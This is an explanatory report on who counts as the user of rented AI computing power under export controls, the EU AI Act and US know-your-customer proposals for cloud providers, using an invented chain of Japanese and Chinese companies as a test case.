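# Who counts as the user of cloud-provided AI computing power in law and regulation

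## Why the owner and the user of AI computing power are often different parties

Artificial intelligence models run on specialised chips, which their owners install by the thousand in data centres. Many companies that develop models own few or none of these chips and instead rent them over a network, which is called cloud computing. The owner of the chips and the company using them are then different parties, often with other parties in between.

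US export controls limit how much AI computing power Chinese companies may access, and European law places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing power to train. Rules like these depend on attribution, the legal step of assigning an amount of computing power to a party so that a duty or prohibition applies to that party. That party could be the hardware owner, the account holder that has the contract, the party that directs the computation, the party that benefits from it, or the corporate group behind any of these. Attribution is simple when one company fills every role, but renting computing power divides the roles among different parties.

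### From the chip to the training job

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the training data. For a large model, this takes thousands of chips working in sync for weeks or months, and there can be many parties between the owner of those chips and their user.

Ownership of AI chips starts with whoever paid for them. This may be the firm that runs the data center, but in some of the largest recent deals it is a company that exists only to hold the equipment. In June 2026 the chip designer Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone launched a $35 billion financing for more than a gigawatt of computing equipment. Apollo (2026) announced that the equipment is for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and goes into sites based on the infrastructure of another company, Fluidstack. According to Quartz (2026), the chips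 belong to a special-purpose vehicle set up by an Apollo unit, not to any of these firms. The vehicle bought the chips with debt and equity and leases them to Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that a second vehicle, backed by $63 billion, will buy and lease out more Broadcom chips in the same way, with deliveries from 2027.

The data-centre operator comes next and supplies the building, electricity, cooling and repairs. The cloud provider runs the software that divides the machines among customers, checks their logins and meters their use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft commonly own the chips and do both of these jobs, but elsewhere the chip owner, data-centre operator and cloud provider may be three separate firms. A reseller may then rent a block of chips from the provider and sublet it in smaller lots. The account holder is whoever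 has the contract with the cloud provider, so a reseller is the provider's account holder and also has account holders of its own.

The engineers who use the chips need not work for the account holder. They may be contractors, or work for a sister company or a laboratory filling somebody else's order. One of them logs in with the account's credentials, copies in the training data and code, and submits a job to a scheduler, a program that assigns free chips to waiting work. The chips each process a share of the data, exchange results and update the weights, and repeat this many thousands of times. The job periodically saves a copy of the weights to storage that the customer controls, and the provider bills for the chips and hours.

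### What a customer can rent

The kind of service determines how much the customer decides. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and runs software it chooses on them. The training job just described is an example of IaaS, in which the provider keeps the machines running while the customer determines what they compute.

In managed training, the customer supplies data, picks a base model and a few settings, and receives an adapted model. The provider's software chooses the machines and runs the job. The customer decides the purpose of the training but may never learn which chips ran the job.

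Customers who buy access to a finished model are even further removed from the hardware. They send a question to Claude or a similar system and pay for the answer. The model's operator typically processes requests from many customers together on the same chips, so no customer has a chip at their disposal, even briefly.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving the suppliers of computing power a role in AI regulation. The proposal covered infrastructure rental and any platform service flexible enough for customers to define their own use of the hardware, but not access to ready-made models. It also covered companies that supply computing power mainly to themselves, because a developer could otherwise escape the rules by calling its consumption internal. This scope depends on what the customer can do with the machines, which is sensible for rules about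 training. It would suit a rule about the harmful use of finished models less well.

Contracts also differ in how long they reserve capacity. On-demand customers rent chips by the hour, if any are free, and pay only while they use them. Customers with reserved capacity commit for months or years and pay whether they use it or not. Large developers mostly reserve capacity. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) describes a confidential prospectus in which Anthropic said that about 80 percent of its planned infrastructure spending falls under agreements that it cannot cancel or must pay for regardless of usage. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it owes Google the difference. A reserved chip can therefore sit idle, or run someone else's job, while the company that reserved it keeps paying. The law could count either the capacity a company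 has reserved or the computing it has done, and the two figures can differ greatly.

### The contracts between Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic's May 2026 agreements with SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, show how a working contract divides the roles of owner and user. They cover capacity in two data-centre clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX describes itself as the clusters' owner and operator, while Anthropic keeps the rights in its models and data. Under the original terms, set out in SpaceX's June 2026 share prospectus (*S-1/A*), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower initial rate, for about 325,000 Nvidia processors. Either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. SpaceX told investors that the structure would let it move the capacity to its own projects if it needed to.

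The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the June terms with those Anthropic filed in October. Under the October terms, two agreements total about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. The earliest date for notice is January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The total could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026).

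Anthropic runs its work on SpaceX's machines. It wrote its own coordination software, which spreads jobs across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, as UA.News also reported. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which says it treats everything it rents as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill was for serving customers, and most of the rest was for training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. An outsider who knew how many processors SpaceX had delivered would still not know how much computation went into any one model.

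Attribution is fairly easy here because the account holder and the directing party are the same company, but the arrangement can still be described in different ways. SpaceX calls the contracts cloud services agreements, while Elon Musk, its chief executive, described the arrangement on X as a 180-day lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A lease normally gives the customer control of a thing, whereas under a service the provider keeps control and the customer gets the benefit. The contract's label does not settle whether the customer has control.

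### Measures and legal terms

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Total FLOP measures the computation used to train a model. It equals the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the seconds they run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, 25,000 H100s need almost four months to reach 10^26 FLOP. That was the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

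Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. It is the chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100, that is about 989 times 16, or roughly 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, has a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Because aggregate TPP measures capacity, it includes idle chips, which add nothing to the number of operations performed (FLOP).

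Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which come from banking, require a firm to establish who a customer is, and often who owns or controls it, before and throughout their business relationship. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, urged the US government to apply such rules to cloud customers above a high threshold of computing power. Their main reason was that the seller of a chip loses track of it after the sale, whereas a cloud provider already meters each customer's use for billing and can cut off access at any time.

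Substance over form is the legal principle of judging an arrangement by what it does and not only by how its documents describe it. The classic American example is a tax case, *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). A shareholder created a company, moved shares into it and dissolved it within days to receive the shares at a lower tax rate. Every step complied with the wording of the statute, but the Supreme Court disregarded the company because it had no business purpose. Applied to computing power, the principle would allow a regulator to look past a contract between two Japanese firms if a third company was in fact running the machines. The principle includes no rule for how far to look, and a court that applies it freely leaves honest firms unsure how their arrangements will be treated.

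### What the law needs a user for

Export controls are meant to prevent certain parties from gaining a capability. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that Chinese companies have been able to use restricted chips by renting them in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on AI chips, had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats BIS's new interim final rule as a significant exception to that advice. The name on the contract is weak evidence of who gains the capability, because a company that receives a trained model through two intermediaries gains much the same capability as one that rents the chips itself.

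The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold counts the computation used to train one model across every data centre involved, rather than the amount of hardware a company owns. The model's provider, roughly the company that develops it or has it developed and puts it on the market, must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These tasks require someone who knows the model and can change it. A company set up only to own chips and collect lease payments could not do any of them, however much hardware it owned.

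Cloud providers have to identify customers before the job starts, using documents an applicant can produce. A clerk opening an account couldn't apply a test that depended on who would profit from a model two years later. The account holder is the natural starting point, and the difficulty is deciding how far the provider must inquire into who else is behind the account.

Tax and accounting rules must assign an asset, its loss of value and the income from it to a particular party. Google, Broadcom and the other parties to the Anthropic chip leases did not want the hardware on their own balance sheets, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Google also guarantees leases on data centres that will house the chips. It could owe up to $44 billion if all of those leases defaulted, and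 it records $815 million of that as a liability. Investors reading Google's accounts want to know who loses money if Anthropic stops paying. Which model the chips were training does not matter to them, but it may be all that matters to an export-control official.

The same company can therefore be the user for one purpose and not for another, much as a person can be resident in a country for tax but not for immigration. As a result, a data-centre firm may have to keep several sets of records about the same racks, and a customer that has satisfied one regulator cannot assume it has satisfied the next. A single definition would be easier to follow, but it would have to fit purposes as different as accounting and enforcing an arms embargo.

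### The test case

An example with invented companies makes the rival answers easier to compare. HostCo owns and runs a data centre in Japan with 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. ResellCo, a Japanese firm, reserves 1,200 of them and resells access to its own customers. HostCo rents out the other 800 itself. ParentCo, a company headquartered in China, has a Japanese subsidiary, SubCo, and has ordered an AI model from LabCo, an independent Japanese laboratory.

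| Chips | Rented from | Rented by |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | ResellCo | SubCo, the Japanese subsidiary of ParentCo |
| 300 | ResellCo | LabCo, which is training a model to ParentCo's order |
| 300 | ResellCo | Customers unrelated to ParentCo |
| 800 | HostCo | Customers unrelated to ParentCo |

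## The hardware owner as the responsible party

HostCo is the easiest company for a regulator to find. It has a building in Japan with a large power connection, and an inspector could count the 2,000 chips there. ResellCo, SubCo and LabCo own none of the chips, and each could move to another provider within weeks. If a law held HostCo responsible for whatever its chips compute, officials would not have to trace anyone else.

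There are also few large data centres, because they cost so much to build. Heim and colleagues named nine leading operators in 2024. Many newer firms now rent out AI chips too, but providers are still far fewer than customers. If the authorities learned that LabCo's training run was unlawful, they could order LabCo to stop, but the order would work only if LabCo obeyed it. HostCo could disconnect the machines itself.

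These advantages come from possessing the chips, and the legal owner may not possess them. A rule that put duties on "owners" would do little good if it applied only to a financing vehicle like the one that leases Broadcom chips to Anthropic. The arguments for making the hardware owner responsible therefore mostly support giving the duties to whoever holds the chips, usually the data-centre operator.

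### The least-cost-avoider argument

There is a more general reason to choose the holder in the economics of tort law, the law of compensation for harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability rules should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law should therefore place a loss on the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost, even if that party did nothing wrong, because it then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm prevented.

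Suppose one rental in 100 leads to an unlawful training run that does $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 per rental. If HostCo could prevent that harm with a $20,000 check on each rental, liability would give it a reason to pay for the check. If ResellCo could do the same check for $5,000 because it already knows its customers, ResellCo would be the better party to hold liable. In theory, the two companies could agree by contract that ResellCo will do the check, whichever of them the law holds liable. In practice, bargaining costs money, and ResellCo's promise to reimburse HostCo is worth nothing if ResellCo goes bankrupt.

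Whether a cloud provider is the least-cost avoider depends on the harm. It clearly is when the danger is that chips will be removed from its data center, because an operator that checks its own racks will notice missing chips long before a customs officer does. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers set up a company in a country such as Malaysia, import chips legally, relabel them and ship them to China. The company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

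It is less clear who is best placed to deal with a barred customer. HostCo can examine the companies that rent 800 of its chips directly, but ResellCo knows more about who uses the other 1,200. LabCo, as the developer, is far better placed than either of them to deal with a dangerous model, since HostCo would have to inspect LabCo's code and data to learn what the model was for.

ParentCo could avoid the harm most cheaply, by not ordering an unlawful model. The law holds HostCo responsible only because ParentCo may be hidden or beyond the reach of the courts. Lawyers call this gatekeeper liability, where the duty falls on a party that can block someone else's wrongdoing. HostCo is therefore the cheapest avoider only among the companies the law can reach, a narrower claim than Calabresi's argument first suggests.

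### Demise charters and time charters

When one company owns a ship and another uses it, who is responsible for the ship under maritime law depends on the charter, the contract for hiring it. Under a demise or "bareboat" charter, the charterer takes over the ship, usually without a crew, and runs it as its own. Under a time charter, the charterer hires the ship for a period and chooses its cargo and ports, while the owner's captain and crew keep sailing and maintaining it. In *Leary v. United States* (1871), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the first, a lease of the vessel, from the second, a contract for a service that leaves the owner's duties unchanged.

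The U.S. Supreme Court's *Guzman v. Pichirilo* (1962) shows how hard it is for an owner to escape those duties. A longshoreman was unloading the *Carib* in Puerto Rico when a shackle broke and a boom fell on him. He sued the ship and its owner, Pichirilo. Pichirilo argued that the ship was under a demise charter to Bordas & Company, the longshoreman's employer. A Puerto Rican statute limited what an injured worker could recover from an employer, so the longshoreman would have lost most of his claim if this defence had succeeded. The trial court rejected it and awarded him $30,000. An appeals court reversed, but the Supreme Court reinstated the finding of liability.

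The Court held that an owner creates a demise only by completely and exclusively giving up "possession, command, and navigation" of the vessel. Anything less is a time charter, a voyage charter, or no charter at all. The owner has to prove the handover, and the burden is heavy because courts are reluctant to find a demise where the dealings fit a lesser arrangement.

Pichirilo's only witness was a partner in Bordas, who testified that the firm paid for the crew, food, repairs and drydocking and gave the owner $200 a month. Those terms fit a demise, but the captain testified that he worked for the owner, and the trial judge did not believe that Bordas operated the boat. The captain's employment alone did not settle the matter, since an owner can demise a ship together with its captain if the captain takes the charterer's orders. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether even a true demise ends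 the owner's duty to provide a seaworthy ship. A year later, in *Reed v. The Yaka* (1963), it described the bareboat charterer as the owner for most purposes and as personally liable.

Cloud contracts vary in a similar way. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical servers and installs its own operating system. In a managed cluster, the provider also runs the operating system, the network and the scheduler, and the customer submits jobs.

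| Arrangement | Who has possession | Who operates the ship or machines | Who chooses the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demise charter | Charterer | Charterer | Charterer |
| Time charter | Owner | Owner | Charterer |
| Bare-metal rental | Provider | Mostly the customer | Customer |
| Managed cluster | Provider | Provider | Customer |

The managed cluster closely resembles a time charter. Bare-metal rental is harder to place because the customer commands the machines in most ways that matter to the computation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1946) found a demise where a contract was worded as the rental of a boat and nobody had proved that the owner kept command of it. A bare-metal provider could point to similar wording in its own contracts, but it still keeps the servers in its locked building, repairs them, and controls their power and network connections. Under the *Guzman*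 test, it has not given up possession, so it would remain responsible. A customer that leased chips and installed them in its own data centre would come much closer to a demise.

The analogy to shipowners is weaker on what the owner is liable for. The liability in Pichirilo arose from a broken shackle, which was part of the ship's equipment and unrelated to the cargo. The equivalent for HostCo would be liability for a security lapse that let someone steal a customer's model, not for the purpose of LabCo's model. The analogy holds better for the burden of proof. HostCo has the contracts and access records, so it is reasonable to presume that it controls its machines until it shows otherwise.

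### Tracking and counting chips

Several proposals attach duties to the hardware itself. U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they are exported or transferred abroad. Companies with an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with. The department could also keep a registry of each chip's location and "current end-user".

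The bill is close to passage but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*) by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By November the Senate had added the measure to its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to unnamed people who spoke to Eastland (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Negotiators had not released that package by 4 December, and Congress still had to pass it. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which is more flexible than the original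 text.

One common method of location verification measures delay. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed up the signal. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Japan from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

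The chip industry has opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible (SIA, 2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that attackers could exploit them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. The Senate bill as introduced had no such clause. With that clause, the law would not require chips to shut themselves down, so the holder would still be responsible for cutting off access.

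Nvidia has since weakened the claim of infeasibility. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their products. It has not said when this requirement will start. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customer sites.

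Location checks would find nothing wrong at HostCo, because all 2,000 chips are in Japan, where they are supposed to be. SubCo and LabCo still use 900 of them for ParentCo's benefit. A registry that listed the end-user would come closer to revealing this, but the bill as introduced does not define that term. HostCo received the chips, ResellCo reserved some of them, and SubCo runs programs on them, so officials would face the same attribution problem when deciding which company to list.

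Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry of chips and a chain of custody that would follow them from the factory to the organisations that use them. They want to make it possible to stop the training of dangerously powerful models, and their precedents include the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They would also build limits into the hardware, such as a cap on a chip's operations or a licence that must be renewed for the chip to keep working, but they accept that some of these mechanisms are not ready.

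A regulator that knows nothing about the customers can still use a chip count to work out the most computation they could have done. At 40 percent of maximum speed, all of HostCo's chips together would need almost five months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. One cluster threshold that Al Ramiah and colleagues cite, 10^20 operations per second, equals the maximum speed of about 100,000 H100s, or 50 data centres like HostCo's. But they point out that better algorithms reduce the computation a capable model needs, so any fixed limit becomes outdated. A regulator also cannot tell from a count whether a developer has combined chips from several data centres for one training run.

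### Ignorance and refusal

A company that owns chips may know little about what they are used for. Heim and colleagues expect that providers can estimate how much computing power a customer uses and whether the customer is training a large model, but cannot check details such as the training data without access to the customer's files. HostCo knows even less about ResellCo's customers, with whom it has no contract. Holding HostCo liable for everything those customers compute would punish it for activity it had no lawful way to discover.

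Holding HostCo liable even when it took care would also give it a reason to turn away honest customers. Suppose a customer would bring in $100,000 of profit, but HostCo would owe a $50 million penalty if the customer proved to be a front for a barred company. HostCo would lose money on average if the chance of that penalty exceeded 1 in 500, so it would reject a whole group of applicants even if 199 out of every 200 were honest. It would refuse too often even if the penalty exactly matched the harm, because its profit does not include what customers gain from the computing.

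Southeast Asia shows some sign of this pressure. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the hardware supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced an entirely new layer of compliance. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", though he did not yet know whether business would slow. He also said his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped customers get approval. This is one supplier's experience and does not show how many lawful customers lose access.

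Lawmakers can reduce both problems by making the holder liable for carelessness rather than for every outcome. The reporting duty in the Chip Security Act, as introduced, applies only when a licence holder obtains credible information. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and refuse to board some passengers, but don't have to know what each one plans to do. They would also limit the duties to workloads costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so most customers would never face the checks. But they warn that developers could move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments took part.

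A duty to check customers does not make HostCo the user. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare preventive checks to payroll tax. An employer must withhold the tax before paying wages, but the income still belongs to the employee. If the law instead attributed all 2,000 chips to HostCo, a ban on Chinese use would not cover them, because HostCo is Japanese, and none would be attributed to ParentCo. The remote access rule avoids that result by tying the holder's duty to the customer's identity. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a data-centre operator may need a licence to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even from chips the operator already has.

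## The account holder and know-your-customer rules

A rule that depends on the customer's identity can most simply define the customer as the account holder. ResellCo is the account holder for most of HostCo's chips, and its own account holders include SubCo and LabCo. ParentCo has no contract with either provider, so a law that counted only account holders as customers would attribute no computing power to it.

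### The case for the contracting party

Providers need to identify the user on the day they open an account, and a contract lets them do this quickly and with fair certainty. HostCo can show an inspector a contract with ResellCo's name, the number of chips and the dates. The inspector would have to read LabCo's correspondence with ParentCo to establish who directs LabCo's training run, and a court might still disagree with the conclusion.

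An account holder has notice of its obligations, because the provider can write legal duties into the contract and knows where to send warnings. A company that merely profits from the computing may never hear of the rule, so punishing it is harder to justify. Privacy is another reason to treat only the account holder as the user. A customer can prove its identity with a few company records, but proving what it computes, and for whom, may mean showing its code, data and client list to a competitor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud computing and develop their own AI models.

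The law also treats a company as a legal person separate from its shareholders. In the classic English case, *Salomon v A Salomon & Co* (1897), Aron Salomon had sold his boot business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that Salomon should pay its debts because the company was only his agent. The House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the company. SubCo likewise has its own assets and obligations, so a law that treats its computing as ParentCo's makes an exception to this principle. Lawmakers can make such exceptions, but companies can reasonably expect them to do so openly and with stated limits.

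ParentCo can get around the account-holder test by choosing who signs. If the law bars Chinese companies from renting chips, SubCo can rent them instead, or LabCo can do the work. US regulators have therefore mostly started with the account holder and then looked, to some extent, at who is behind it.

### Executive Order 13984 and the scheme for frontier AI

US customer checks for cloud computing began as a measure against hackers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers were renting American servers for theft and espionage, then moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the department to propose rules requiring US providers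 of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign customers.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted know-your-customer rules to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Microsoft had already called for a similar scheme, and Egan and Heim worked out how it could operate. Only customers above a threshold of total computation would face the checks. They suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. A provider can convert the chip-hours on a customer's bill into FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation) without looking at the customer's code or data. It would receive warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer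 that reached the threshold without passing the checks.

Such a customer would have to supply its registration documents, the names of its directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of its purpose. Where relevant, the provider would also ask about anyone the customer sublet the computing power to. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs would include strong links to a country of concern and an unclear source of funds. Checking the source of funds might reveal ParentCo's payments to LabCo.

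But LabCo would probably never reach the threshold. At 40 percent of maximum speed, its 300 chips would need more than two and a half years to perform 10^25 operations, and common estimates for training GPT-4 are about twice as many operations. Egan and Heim accept that a high threshold misses smaller models with dangerous specialised uses. They prefer this to collecting more information than officials could use.

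In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 added AI to the earlier order. It directed the Commerce Department to extend the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers and to require reports when foreign persons trained certain large models. The department combined the requirements of both orders in its 2024 KYC proposal.

### How the 2024 proposal identifies customers

The proposal covers US companies and their foreign branches but not their foreign subsidiaries, so it would not cover HostCo, a Japanese company. To see how the rules would work, suppose HostCo were a US company running its data centre through a Japanese branch.

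*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024) defines a customer as a person or entity that contracts with an IaaS provider to create or maintain an account. The provider first determines whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, it has no further duties for that account. Otherwise, it collects each foreign party's name, address, contact details, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses that party uses to access the account. It then checks these details through documents or other means until it can reasonably believe it knows who the customer is.

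Each provider would write its own identification programme, suited to its size and risks. The programme would have to state when the provider will refuse an applicant, restrict an account during the checks, or close an account. The provider would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

The proposal first goes beyond the party to the contract when it requires providers to identify the customer's beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If five people each own 20 percent, none meets the ownership test. The provider then has to rely on substantial control, a term the department left undefined and asked the public to comment on.

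Only an individual can be a beneficial owner, so ParentCo cannot be SubCo's beneficial owner even if it holds every share. The provider would have to look past ParentCo to find an individual with enough ownership or control. If thousands of investors held ParentCo's shares, the provider might list a manager in Tokyo in SubCo's file and no shareholders. The 50 percent ownership rules used elsewhere in export control are better suited to finding a parent company.

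The proposal also covers resellers' customers. HostCo would have to ensure that ResellCo ran an equivalent identification programme, and give the government a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If HostCo learned that ResellCo was not checking its customers, it would have to take steps to close ResellCo's account. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that ResellCo had not fixed the problem. ResellCo would therefore identify both SubCo and LabCo. Identification would stop at LabCo, which is not a reseller because it supplies ParentCo with a model, not computing power.

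### Reports of large training runs

The duty to report large training runs reaches furthest beyond the parties to the contract. It covers any transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The provider must report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The duty also applies if the provider has reason to believe that such a transaction has occurred or deliberately ignores the facts. The report includes the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and how the model's weights are protected. The department left the technical definition of a large model for later.

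Section 7.308 of the draft gives four examples:

| Example | Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A foreign company signs an agreement with a US provider to train a large model on the provider's machines | Covered |
| 2 | A US company invests in a foreign company, partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a large model | Covered |
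| 3 | A US company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign company, but later has reason to believe that it will meet the conditions for a large one | Becomes covered |
| 4 | A US company agrees to train a large model for a foreign company on equipment in a third company's building | Covered; the company training the model reports |

A simple account-holder test would cover the first example. In the third and fourth, the foreign company need not have an account or run any software. Ordering a model, as ParentCo does from LabCo, is enough to bring the transaction within the rule. The fourth example also shows that the company training the model must report, not the owner of the building.

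These examples fit awkwardly with the rest of the draft. An IaaS customer runs its own software, but a company ordering a finished model does not. The reporting duty applies to US IaaS providers, but the last two examples describe the company doing the training only as a US person. A specialist laboratory that rents all its chips could reasonably ask whether the duty applies to it.

The duty is also less effective for LabCo than the examples suggest, because an accurate report could name LabCo and leave out ParentCo. LabCo is itself a foreign person, so if its model were large enough, ResellCo would have to report the run to HostCo, which would pass the report to the government. The report must include details of the foreign customer and its beneficial owners, but no field is clearly meant for whoever ordered the model.

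### The proposal's status

The repeal of Executive Order 14110 (mentioned in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*) removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the reseller checks. It did not revoke Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in 2021 and which supports the basic identification programme. The department could still complete that programme if the order remains in effect.

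The text was still a proposal in March 2025, and it is unclear what has happened since to the proposal or to Executive Order 13984. Providers do not have to follow the draft unless the department issues a final rule.

### SB 1047 and the January 2026 chip rule

California's legislature passed a narrower version, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024. It would have applied to operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, far above HostCo's capacity. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep access records and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly, but would not have had to identify beneficial owners. Governor Gavin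 Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not their use was risky. Senate Bill 53, which California adopted a year later, does not require cloud providers to check their customers.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made customer checks a condition for exporting some chips to China and Macau. Under the rule, BIS reviews applications for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). The applicant must describe how the buyer will screen its customers to keep military and other barred users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also list the intended remote users of any rental service that are located or headquartered in one of eight places, including China,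 Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one.

This list would identify the companies in the test case better than the 2024 proposal would. If HostCo's data centre were in Macau and its chips had arrived under such a licence, the list would include SubCo, a Japanese company, because its parent is Chinese. It would not include LabCo, which is Japanese and independent.

Another condition would still affect LabCo. The exporter must verify that companies renting the chips will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to any end user that the licence does not disclose, unless BIS authorises it. LabCo therefore could not deliver the finished model to an undisclosed ParentCo without that authorisation. When one company trains a model for another, the condition covers the company receiving the model as well as the account holder.

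The exporter has to get much of this information from the buyer, so the list is only as reliable as the buyer's own checks. The rule also does not affect HostCo's data centre in Japan, because the new review policy applies only to exports to end users in China and Macau.

### Cost and effectiveness

The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide partly because the department did not know whether the rules would affect about 25 firms or as many as 1,837. It expected that identifying a customer and keeping the records would take an average of 20 minutes.

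The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and web-hosting companies, called these figures unrealistic. It cited a survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and taking 31 to 210 days to finish it. One member estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme.

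These objections are serious for a rule that covers foreign customers of every size, including those on free trials, but they matter much less for large training runs. Even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.01 percent to the cost of a $50 million run. Egan and Heim also point out that orders this large usually go through a sales team and that customers already have ownership details ready for their banks.

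The critics also doubted that the checks would work. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that hackers can give false details or take over legitimate accounts, and urged the government to revise or rescind Executive Order 13984. Both he and the coalition relied on a 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security found that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

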